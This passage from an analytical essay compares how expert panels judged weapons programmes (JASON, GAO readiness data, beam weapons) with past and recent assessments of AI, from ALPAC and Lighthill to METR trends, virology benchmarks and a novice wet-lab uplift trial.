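Some of JASON's government sponsors told Finkbeiner that its members were often "arrogant and naive", but also smart and reliably objective. A former intelligence official told Defense News of seeing only one JASON study in more than a decade of work, and said its findings "didn't really represent reality". One anonymous opinion of one study is not much evidence, but it is hard to refute because most of JASON's reports are secret.

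Outsiders often know less about the programme. The Congressional Budget Office had no Pentagon briefing on Golden Dome, so its estimate could be wrong for reasons it had no way to discover. This is a good reason to give reviewers access rather than ignore them, and an agency that withholds its data should not be able to dismiss a review for lacking it.

Independent scientists may also lack engineering experience. When Vannevar Bush left the aircraft-engine companies out of his jet propulsion committee, he avoided a conflict of interest but lost the people who knew most about Whittle's type of compressor. A group that picks its own members can also lack relevant expertise. JASON consisted of physicists at first and added other scientists only "after some acrimony", in Finkbeiner's words. When it took on biologists in the 1990s, it had to train its physicists to work with them.

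Political leanings are harder to measure. The policy statement by the American Physical Society's council gave critics a reason to suspect the 1987 study of beam weapons, although the study's verdict was correct. FAS argues that JASON is protected from political appointees because it chooses its own members, but this would not correct a leaning the members shared. Publishing the calculations helps more, because a hostile expert can then check them, as Canavan did in 1987.

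Some reviewers can be insiders. The 1987 study group included Petras Avizonis of the air force's weapons laboratory, and Mogens Bramson gave up his stake in Whittle's engine before judging it. Both arrangements brought in practical knowledge without letting the programme control the verdict.

### Technology readiness levels

Government agencies also use a more routine check of how far engineers have tested each new technology that a system depends on. They rate each one on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 to 9. In the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*, level 1 means that someone has observed and reported the basic principles, level 3 is proof of concept, and level 4 is a component that works in a laboratory. At level 6 a prototype works in conditions relevant to its use, and at level 9 the system is in operation.

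The hafnium bomb never securely reached level 1 of the scale, yet DARPA had a panel planning mass production. Even officials who knew no nuclear physics could have used the scale to see that this planning was premature.

GAO, Congress's auditors, compared programmes that started with mature technologies with those that did not. It counted a technology as mature once a prototype had worked in a realistic environment, roughly level 7 on the technology readiness scale. The Pentagon's policy accepted level 6. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) covered 62 weapon programmes, and only 16% of those assessed had all their critical technologies mature when development began.

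| Average change from the first full estimate | Mature at the start | Immature at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost, weighted by programme size | 2.6% | 32.3% |
| Development cost, simple average | 7% | 56% |
| Cost per unit, weighted by programme size | less than 1% | 30% |
| Cost per unit, simple average | 21% | 31% |
| Delay | less than 1 month | more than 20 months |

GAO put the weighted cost figures in its main text and the simple averages in a footnote. The difference in development cost is large by both methods. The difference in cost per finished weapon shrinks from about 30 percentage points to 10 when every programme counts equally, so a few expensive programmes must account for much of the weighted difference. The previous year's edition of GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* found a similar gap in development costs (4.8% against 34.9%).

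These comparisons can't prove that immature technology caused the overruns. A stealthy helicopter is likely to start with less mature technology than a transport aircraft, but it would probably run into more trouble anyway. The problem is worse in an example that GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* reprints from 1999. The Comanche helicopter, whose technologies started at levels 3 to 5, had cost growth of 101%, while a Jaguar car whose cruise control and voice controls were at level 8 had none. GAO acknowledges that Comanche's budget and plans also changed for other reasons. Still, unfinished inventions plausibly cause delays, because engineers can't settle a design around a part without knowing its final size, weight and performance.

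The levels are also a limited guide to feasibility, because they record how far testing has gone but not how hard the next step will be or whether the weapon will work against an opponent. The Airborne Laser passed an impressive flight test but lacked the range for its mission. GAO's guide warns that programme managers tend to be optimistic about maturity, and that an assessment may be out of date within one to six months. On one weather satellite programme, further testing showed that a technology was less mature than managers had thought.

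The Pentagon still starts programmes with immature technologies, even though the problem is known. Its "middle tier" programmes are supposed to produce a prototype or a usable weapon within two to five years. In several annual reviews, GAO found that almost half of them had started with immature technologies. *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (Army Times, 2026) reports that GAO considered seven of the eight current projects immature, and that a GAO director blamed this for the lack of faster results. The Pentagon has accepted GAO's recommendation that such programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately.

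### Why programmes promise too much

Lin gives several reasons why officials keep starting programmes too early. One is the planning fallacy, the habit of estimating time and cost from a best case instead of from what happened to similar projects. Another is that the army, navy and air force compete for money and missions, which encourages each to make its own projects sound promising. Managers also have little to gain from being frank about a programme's problems if it could lose its budget next year.

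The manager may be exaggerating deliberately, which Lin calls strategic misrepresentation, or may honestly believe the optimistic story. People often ask "Can I believe this?" about good news and "Must I believe this?" about bad news, so they accept good news on weak evidence and reject bad news even when the evidence is strong. Lin points out that outsiders usually cannot tell self-deception from deliberate exaggeration, and that both can have the same effect on a budget.

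However, the distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Figures from past projects can correct an honest mistake about timing, but they will not stop someone from proposing a schedule they know is unrealistic. An official therefore also needs estimates from people whose careers do not depend on the programme.

Military culture adds to the pressure. Soldiers learn not to give up on a mission, and managers may treat a technical objection as defeatism. James Abrahamson, who ran the Strategic Defense Initiative, said that "we can do just about anything, technically" if the country decided to. Future Combat Systems was the army's plan for a network of new vehicles, drones and sensors. Researchers at RAND, a think tank, found that its managers had felt they needed to stay positive to keep people motivated. Halfway through the development schedule, 42 of the program's 44 critical technologies were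 still immature, according to GAO. The army had spent $12 billion by then and later cancelled the program.

Planners also forget that opponents will respond. In the early 1970s the United States put several warheads on each missile, and officials expected to keep this advantage for a generation. The Soviet Union soon did the same with larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Lin calls this mistake the fallacy of the last move, and a review of countermeasures should catch it.

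Lin's explanations are plausible, and psychologists have documented several of these biases. But his examples are mainly programmes that disappointed, and he does not test whether successful programmes had less rivalry or more honest managers. His explanations may therefore describe how most large weapons programmes start, including successful ones.

### Lin's remedies and the GPS objection

Most of Lin's remedies are meant to make officials commit money more slowly. Lin wants advocates to state at the outset the timescale on which they expect a technology to deliver, and technically trained managers to run programmes, with go or no-go decisions tied to readiness levels. Lin also wants independent reviewers to look for hidden assumptions early and throughout development, and spending to rise only as tests succeed.

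He also wants military units to try many small, cheap ideas of their own. He estimates that they get less than 1% of the $384 billion the Pentagon planned to invest in weapons and research in 2026. Small trials guard against wrong dismissals because an idea that one panel rejects can still be tested elsewhere. This approach works for drones and software but not for warships.

Strict reviews could also stop valuable work, and Lin himself gives the best example, the satellite navigation system GPS. Many people in the 1970s doubted that it was feasible, and in 1977 GAO criticised the project because its future users had not formally established that they needed it. Even at the start of the 1991 Gulf War, portable receivers weighed 8 kg and were difficult to use. GPS is now part of nearly every American military vehicle, aircraft and guided weapon, and commanders worry about depending on it too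 much.

This is a serious problem for the advice to start from a mission requirement. Users may not know that they need something until they have tried it, and most uses of a general tool like GPS appear later. A reviewer in 1977 could have fairly criticized the paperwork and still missed the value of the system. But the criticism did not stop GPS, and one famous success cannot show how often strict reviews stop good ideas. Lin notes that people hear little about innovations that turned out not to be worth the trouble.

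Funding in stages can reduce the conflict. Suppose ten proposed weapons would cost $1 billion each, and only one, worth $20 billion, would work.

| Policy | Cost | Value | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject all ten | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build all ten | $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Test each for $50 million, then build the one that passes | $1.5 billion | $20 billion | $18.5 billion |

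A panel that rejected all ten would be right nine times out of ten and still produce the worst result. Testing gives a much better result, but only because the example assumes that a cheap test can identify the weapon that works. No such test existed for the uranium bomb, so officials had to commit to building enormous plants based on a calculation that a second group of scientists had checked.

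## Does the record of judging weapons carry over to AI?

AI should be easier to review than weapons, because anyone with an internet connection can test an AI model, while nobody could cheaply test an atomic bomb before building one. Governments have been asking experts to assess AI since the 1960s, and three well-known reviews, from 1966, 1973 and 2017, are old enough to check. Each described the methods of its day fairly accurately. The reviewers, or more often their readers, went wrong when they treated the limits of those methods as limits of the whole field.

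### Machine translation in 1966

By 1963 the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation research for about a decade, mainly because they wanted to read Russian documents. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Two members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it, according to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), a history of the affair.

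ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as turning a foreign text into a useful English one without human translation or editing. The committee found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text by that definition, and that "none is in immediate prospect".

The committee could base this verdict on tests of working systems. In one study, people who read unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension. After a human editor corrected the machine's output, readers were still 11% slower and scored 13% lower. Researchers at Georgetown University had resorted to such editing after eight years of work. Their edited translations cost more than ordinary translation and took slightly longer.

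ALPAC also explained why people had expected better machine translation. In 1954 Georgetown and IBM had demonstrated a program that translated selected Russian sentences into clear English. The committee printed some of those translations beside recent ones of ordinary scientific text, which were harder to read, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins considers the comparison a major flaw, because the 1954 program handled only a restricted set of sentences. The comparison was unfair to the newer systems, but it showed why the demonstration had misled people. A missile test against a single target on a known path misleads people in the same way.

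The committee then asked whether anyone needed the technology. The government's employment service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and not one request for a full-time translator. ALPAC preferred computer aids for human translators. In a German military experiment, translators took 66% longer on average with ordinary dictionaries than with a glossary tailored to the text, of the kind a computer could produce. Professional translators now routinely use such tools, so ALPAC was right to endorse them.

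Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and convinced the public that machine translation was hopeless. ALPAC's wording was milder, calling quick success "very unlikely" but admitting that nobody could rule it out. It also quoted Victor Yngve, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would someday be feasible and economical. Officials at the academy worried that readers would take the report as a reason to stop all research on computers and language, so they asked the committee's chairman for a separate statement. He recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on that research.

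The report was only one cause of the decline. Several projects had ended before it appeared, and others lasted into the 1970s. But Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, found only a few left and observed that enthusiasm had faded.

ALPAC's verdict on machine translation counts as a correct dismissal because it was about the immediate future, and no usable system appeared in that time. Many people remembered the verdict as "machine translation is hopeless", which would count as a wrong dismissal, since anyone in late 2026 can get a usable translation of a Russian physics paper in seconds. ALPAC also judged need narrowly. It considered American agencies' need to read Russian, and Hutchins faults it for overlooking commerce and industry.

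### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests to fund AI, and its chairman wanted an independent opinion from outside the field. He chose James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, who spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) is one person's view, like Lindemann's of the V-2.

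Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain. He was much harsher about the work meant to connect them, which he called "building robots". This included general programs for solving problems and using language. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program has to consider grows rapidly as a problem gets bigger.

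Chess shows how this works. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so the number of lines of play to examine is roughly

lines of play = 30^(number of moves ahead)

Looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, involves examining about 810,000 lines of play, and looking six ahead involves about 730 million. A computer 30 times as fast can look only one move further. If computers double in speed every two years, gaining that move takes about a decade.

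John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that much of their work was about finding ways to search less. He also objected that Lighthill had left out AI's own scientific aim, which was to study how problems can be solved, whether by animals or machines. This complaint was fair, because Lighthill's report judged basic research mostly by its use to other subjects. But McCarthy conceded that some colleagues had invented general schemes for intelligence and published predictions that failed. He expected one such scheme to "eventually prove adequate".

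Lighthill's most important forecast covered only the 20th century. He reported that people who had studied the work generally thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge by the end of the century. This was correct, and he was right to doubt the scientists who had written to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He also refused to base any decision on speculation about the period after 2000, so the general-purpose models of the 2020s do not count against him.

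He judged individual tasks less accurately. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach", but by 1989 researchers had trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes. In 1972 the best chess programs played like good club players, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, mostly by searching very fast. Faster computers therefore achieved more than the argument about explosive growth suggested.

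According to an introduction published with the archived copy, the report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme came in 1982.

A program that examines every possibility still faces the combinatorial explosion. Modern systems avoid much of it by learning which possibilities are worth examining. They can now discuss almost any subject, write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. Lighthill correctly identified what was wrong with the general-purpose programs of 1972, but his readers could infer little from this about programs that would work differently.

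### JASON and general intelligence

In 2016 the Pentagon's research office asked JASON to explain recent advances in AI and to say whether they were leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do any task a human can. In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the panel was enthusiastic about deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, and expected AI to be integral to most future military systems. By April 2018, American forces in Iraq and Syria were using algorithms to identify targets faster, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018).

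JASON was much less impressed by progress toward AGI. When asked whether researchers had made the necessary breakthroughs, it answered "Generally speaking, no". It saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI to match the one in AI, and advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research "modest".

This was a fair description of 2016, when each system did one kind of task. AlphaGo had just beaten a world champion at the board game Go, but it could do nothing else. JASON also found that, apart from some special cases, neural networks depended on large sets of labelled examples, such as tagged photographs. Nobody could label examples of everything that people do, so general ability seemed remote.

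Developers soon found a way to train models without labelled data. In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. Developers trained transformers to predict the next word in ordinary text, which already contains the answer. The resulting models could translate, write programs and answer questions without separate training for each task. People still disagree about whether the models of late 2026 amount to AGI, but JASON's suggestion that deep learning "may impact AGI only modestly" now looks wrong. The panel had treated a limit of one training method as a limit on how general deep learning could become, much as the turbine committee of 1940 assumed that any gas turbine would be as heavy as the industrial ones.

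JASON printed a picture of a street musician and noted that no existing system could discuss whether a passer-by was going to leave a tip, but allowed that deep learning might manage this with enough data about human behaviour. Current models can do this.

The panel's summary was too optimistic about driverless cars. In it, the panel stated that policy now limited them more than technology did. The panel was closer to the truth in a later chapter, where it warned that driverless military vehicles would need at least a decade of challenging work, and that civilian ones were only just becoming acceptable in "benign environments". Driverless taxis now operate in several cities, but only after their developers spent years on further engineering.

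As with ALPAC, the public version of the verdict was stronger than the original. The trade publication ITPro ran the headline *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*. JASON had been dismissive, writing that such threats seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists, but it had not ruled them out. The phrase "no present signs" covers only the present, so it cannot be scored as a forecast. Anyone who relied on it for planning after about 2020 would have been badly misled.

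### How AI differs from a weapon

Lin distinguishes "artifactual" technologies, such as lasers and hypersonic missiles, from "architectural" ones, which organise things that already exist. One of his architectural examples is the shipping container, a plain steel box that transformed transport because ships, cranes and lorries could all handle it. Physics and manufacturing limit what an artifactual technology can do. An architectural one can change faster and more cheaply because it doesn't require manufacturing new hardware.

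Start-ups that sell software-based weapons call AI the leading example of an architectural technology, and say this makes it more likely than any laser to be revolutionary. Lin is more cautious, noting that most military systems combine both types, that large programs usually grow out of smaller ones, and that military testing and secrecy rules slow even simple updates. Forecasts about information technology have come true more often than forecasts about hardware, but the information technology questions were easier than those about AI's limits.

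AI also depends on physical things, including chips and electricity, but reviewers can rarely use physics to rule out an advance in AI early. Two numbers were enough to show that the hafnium bomb would use more energy than it released. Nobody has a similar calculation showing that AI must stop near its present level. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics clearly allows a great deal of intelligence for very little power.

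A reviewer of AI can usually test a working system, as ALPAC did, but a failed test may reflect the tester's lack of skill. Unlike a laser, an AI model often gives better answers when it has better instructions, extra tools or further training. Without elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, a test shows only the minimum that the model can do.

Models also have abilities that nobody designed. Engineers build an interceptor for a known purpose, but the developers who first trained models to predict text were not trying to build a translator or a hacking tool. A panel asked about one mission can therefore easily miss another. The 1987 physicists missed the use of lasers against drones for this reason, even though the machines they were examining had only a few possible uses.

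Delay also matters more for AI than for weapons. ALPAC first met in April 1964 and published its report in November 1966, 31 months later. If AI models' abilities doubled every seven months, they would grow about 20-fold in that time, and the report would describe a system nobody used any more. JASON's review took about half a year, or roughly one doubling.

Finally, much of the best evidence about AI belongs to private companies. A government that pays for a weapon can order the programme to open its files to reviewers, though it often chooses not to. AI developers mostly decide what outsiders see. In November 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of progress at Anthropic. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help others speed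 up their own work.

### How quickly a hundredfold gap can close

The performance gap was the most useful figure in the 1987 study of beam weapons. It can mislead a reviewer of AI, because the size of a gap means little without the speed at which it is closing. When a quantity grows by regular doubling, the time needed is

time to close the gap = log₂(gap) × doubling time

where log₂(gap) is the number of doublings needed. A hundredfold gap takes 6.6 doublings. In 2025 METR estimated that the length of the software tasks AI models could complete, measured by how long skilled people take over them, had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a hundredfold gap closes in 46 months, or just under four years.

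Lasers improved much more slowly. The power of iodine lasers rose 200-fold between the 1987 study and the Airborne Laser's test in 2010, an average of one doubling every three years.

| Performance gap | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 4.3 | 2.5 years | 13 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 3.9 years | 20 years |
| 10,000 times | 13.3 | 7.8 years | 40 years |
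| 100,000 times | 16.6 | 9.7 years | 50 years |

Even the three-year figure makes lasers look more predictable than they were, because it comes from only two data points, and the 1987 group had no steady trend to extend. Deuterium fluoride lasers followed a different path. The largest had already passed 1 megawatt by 1987, but the study's chairmen thought nobody could scale it up much further.

In its latest assessment, from November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This does not mean the seven-month doubling time can simply be halved, because the two estimates cover different periods and kinds of evidence. But if a doubling took three and a half months, a hundredfold gap would close in less than two years.

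Small changes in the trend greatly affect how long it takes to close a large gap. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 20% longer than the one before, closing a hundredfold gap takes nearly seven years. If each instead takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes about three years. Progress could slow because it has depended on rapid growth in spending on chips and electricity, which cannot continue forever. It could also speed up, since AI models now help with the research that improves them.

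Extrapolation also fails when the measured quantity is not what the mission requires. METR's 2025 figure was for tasks that a model completed half the time, but many jobs need a much higher success rate. Well-specified tasks also leave out work in which someone must first find out what the problem is. If a mission depends on several advances, it has to wait for the slowest. Better software alone would not have made the beam weapons work, because they also needed better mirrors and satellites that could survive an attack. For many dangerous uses of AI, nobody knows how much ability is enough, so the gap that the formula requires can't be calculated.

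### Will claims about AI shrink in practice?

Some people expect claims about AI to prove exaggerated, as claims about weapons often did. The language is similar. Lin quotes General James Rainey, then head of the command that plans the US Army's future, who said in 2024 that the present changes were as significant as the nuclear arms race and potentially even the Industrial Revolution. Lin treats such statements as signs of what officials consider important, since they do not come from tests.

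The tests he describes had mixed results. AI helps American satellites detect missile launches earlier and predicts part failures on more than 3,000 military aircraft. But an experimental program for recognising missiles was trained on pictures of a single missile seen at an angle, and it worked only about 25% of the time when it had to find several missiles seen from almost directly above. It reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers. Another system was supposed to detect approaching people by how they moved. Marines evaded it by hiding under cardboard boxes, carrying a small tree in front of them or turning somersaults.

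News outlets reported the missile test in 2021, so it is poor evidence of what a model could recognise in late 2026, but the cause of the failure is still relevant. Programs often do worse in conditions unlike those they were trained in, and the marines created such conditions on purpose, as any opponent would. ALPAC's comparison of selected sentences with ordinary text showed a similar weakness 60 years ago.

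Other people think that reviewers of AI now err mainly by underestimating it. One of their best examples comes from JASON. In 1997 *The New York Times* said that a computer would need something like human intuition to play Go well, and that beating a human champion would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing". AlphaGo won 19 years later by combining neural networks with large-scale search, which JASON did not consider a breakthrough in general thinking. Lighthill's remark about handwriting and the street musician's tips are similar examples. The sceptics pictured how a person does the task, correctly noted that machines could not do it that way, and did not expect them to succeed another way. The British specialists who imagined a 60-tonne rocket full of cordite had made much the same mistake.

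These examples do not give a rate of error, because optimists' failures are just as easy to list. Lighthill's correspondents expected machines with general intelligence in the 1980s, and JASON thought the technology for driverless cars was nearly ready. Lin cites Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The law fits machine translation well, but it would fit almost any history because it does not define the short run or the long run.

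Sceptics and promoters of AI are often talking about different claims. Sceptics have been most wrong when they said that a machine could not do a task at all, and promoters when they said that it would soon do the task dependably outside a demonstration. An army needs dependability, so its experience supports the sceptics, but someone who wants to misuse AI may not need a dependable system.

Suppose a program succeeds 25% of the time. This would be useless for choosing targets, because three out of four choices would be wrong. But a criminal trying to break into computers can try ten times, and if each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is

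1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 0.94

or 94%. A reviewer who called this program unreliable would be right, and a bank that took the verdict as reassurance would probably be robbed. The calculation assumes that failures cost little and that the criminal can tell when an attempt has worked. Both are often true of computer attacks, but much less often of making a biological weapon, where each attempt takes materials and weeks of laboratory work.

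## How have expert assessments of dangerous AI capabilities held up so far?

Events have already tested several recent assessments of whether AI could help people make biological weapons or break into computers. Only one came from a traditional expert panel, and the others were surveys of specialists or judgements by a government agency. Their errors included both overestimates and underestimates of what AI could do.

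### Could AI design a virus?

The US Defense Department asked the National Academies whether AI tools could help someone design a biological agent capable of causing an epidemic. A committee gave its answer in the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). It looked only at specialised tools that learn from biological data, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, and left out general chatbots. It considered three tasks of increasing difficulty:

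- Designing a toxin: existing tools could do this, but the harm would probably be local.
- Making an existing pathogen more dangerous: tools might predict a few relevant features, but the available data were too poor for much more.
- Designing a virus from scratch: no tool could do this.

The committee formally concluded that AI tools "currently cannot be used to de novo [from scratch] design and subsequently build" systems that replicate "as transmissible biological agents with epidemic or pandemic potential". This claim is narrow because it covers only agents that could cause an epidemic, concerns building them as well as designing them, and applies only to the tools of the time.

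The National Academies committee made a broader claim in its summary, the part busy officials are most likely to read. It wrote that no available tool could "design a virus de novo", without limiting this to dangerous viruses, and added that nobody knew of any data that could train such a tool.

Later in 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute in California posted a paper about viruses they had designed with an AI model called Evo. Science published it in August 2026. According to The New York Times (2026), Evo had learned patterns from about nine trillion letters of DNA. The researchers trained it further on about 15,000 relatives of a well-studied virus that infects only bacteria. Evo then generated 700,000 genomes, of which the team made 285. Sixteen of these produced working viruses, and some multiplied faster than the natural one. None is a threat to people, and the researchers had kept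 viruses that infect humans out of the training data.

This result does not refute the formal conclusion, because a virus of bacteria cannot cause a human epidemic. But the conclusion is best recorded as unrefuted rather than confirmed, since responsible researchers will not try to design a pandemic virus just to find out whether a committee was right. Similarly, when a government cancels a weapon on a panel's advice, no one learns whether the panel was right, though with a pandemic virus there is a very good reason not to run the test.

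The broader claim held up much less well. Within a year, a tool called Evo had designed working viruses, using genome sequences that very probably existed when the committee was writing. Elsewhere in the report, the committee described de novo design as working without any existing example. By that strict definition even the summary was right, because Evo had thousands of examples. Oliver Crook, an Oxford protein chemist who was not involved, cautioned that Evo's viruses were very similar to natural ones. But an official who read only the summary would have been surprised by the news a few months later. The committee itself had turned a careful verdict into a stronger one, whereas with the 1966 report on machine translation it was mostly readers who did so.

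The committee's reasoning held up in part. It expected AI to suggest many designs that laboratories would then have to test, and 269 of Evo's 285 genomes failed. It had also argued that designing a new viral pathogen would require data linking genetic sequences to their effects, not just the sequences. Evo produced working viruses without such data, but its task required nothing more. The experiment did not show whether a model could control how a virus spreads or how much harm it does.

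The committee also recommended deciding beforehand which advances should prompt a new assessment. One of its examples was a model that could "predictably generate" a new virus able to replicate. A success rate of one in 18 arguably falls short of that standard, but it is close enough to justify a new assessment. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told The New York Times that there was still no consensus on how to judge the danger of a virus designed by AI.

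### When would a model match expert virologists?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark about solving practical problems in virology laboratories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, virologists wrote its 322 questions to be hard to answer with a web search.

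The virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025, and it outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields. It still got more than half the questions wrong, so it was not a reliable adviser on very hard problems.

AI models had improved quickly on biology benchmarks. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the text-only questions rose more than fourfold over those 29 months, a rate of at least one doubling every 15 months.

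Experts had expected much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. The median respondent thought this would not happen until after 2030, according to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

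The institute and SecureBio then checked and found that o3 had already matched the top team in April 2025, within months of the survey, so the forecast was more than five years too late. The check was also cheap. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant to measure how well a group of experts did on the test.

In the same survey, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team. AI has since done so, but when the institute asked 77 people a similar question after o3's result, their median was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the surveys used different groups and defined an epidemic slightly differently. Still, either the first group overestimated how much the test result would raise the risk, or the second group gave the result too little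 weight.

Developers still use the test, though often only part of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes Beam, which ranks among the best models on the test. The test's current version has 279 questions, but 172 need images, and Beam answered only the other 107. Its developers warn against treating this result as a score on the full test.

### Did this knowledge help beginners in a laboratory?

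Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. A model's score on written questions does not show how much uplift it would give someone at a laboratory bench. The best public evidence on this comes from a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, working alone in an equipped laboratory with no instructions beyond the goal of each task.

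The tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus of the kind that delivers gene therapies. The researchers decided in advance that the main measure would be how many people completed all three core tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

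Other results were better for AI. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. They chose this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure.

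So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. For an increase to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

The people planning the trial had expected far more successes. So had 30 superforecasters (forecasters with excellent records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed before the results were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median forecasts. The last column of the table shows the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

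| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed. They predicted 27%, but even at the top of the trial's uncertainty range for the main measure, 2.62 times the internet group's rate, only about 17% would have succeeded. They were probably wrong about uplift too, but the trial results do not rule out their predicted ratio of 2.3, which falls within that range.

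Parry and colleagues rank the virologists last because their forecasts of both success rates were much too high. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. But the virologists predicted the smallest relative benefit from AI, and their ratio of 1.3 is close to the combined estimate of 1.4, though with only 17 virologists, the close match may be luck.

### Too slow on the test, too high in the laboratory

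Specialists in the same field underestimated how well AI models would do on the virology test, then overestimated how much the models would help beginners in the laboratory. These forecasts were about different things. On the test, a model only had to answer questions that experts had written clearly and in technical language. In the laboratory, the result also depended on a beginner who did not know what to ask, and who had to notice any mistakes in the model's answers and carry out the work by hand.

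An invented example shows how little perfect advice can add. Suppose 60% of beginners can find the right procedure online, and one in ten of those can carry it out within eight weeks. Then 6% succeed. If an AI model gives every beginner the right procedure, the figure rises only to 10%, because nine in ten still fail in the lab. Someone who thought knowledge was the main obstacle would expect a much larger improvement.

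The trial's records fit this explanation fairly well. Models often recommended the wrong materials for the DNA assembly task, and beginners could not easily tell. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows how to do something with your hands. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

Experts also misjudged which parts of the work were hard. The planners expected keeping cells alive to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. It is therefore too simple to call hands-on skill the obstacle without saying which skills.

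Forecasters may also generally expect too much from experiments. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters, on average, overestimate the effects of treatments in social science studies. This tendency could explain the error about the laboratory experiment without any mistake specific to AI, but it would not explain the error about the virology test.

The trial may overstate the risk in some ways and understate it in others. It provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and it let people practise the steps separately instead of completing them as one project. But it lasted only eight weeks, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and the models are now more than a year old. The researchers warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

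After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They predicted that if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, 7% of the AI group would succeed, rising to 11% in 2030. They could now be making the opposite mistake and underestimating AI, if they have taken one result from 2025 as a guide to models that improve every few months. Repeating the trial with newer models would test this.

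### Forecasts of AI-assisted computer attacks

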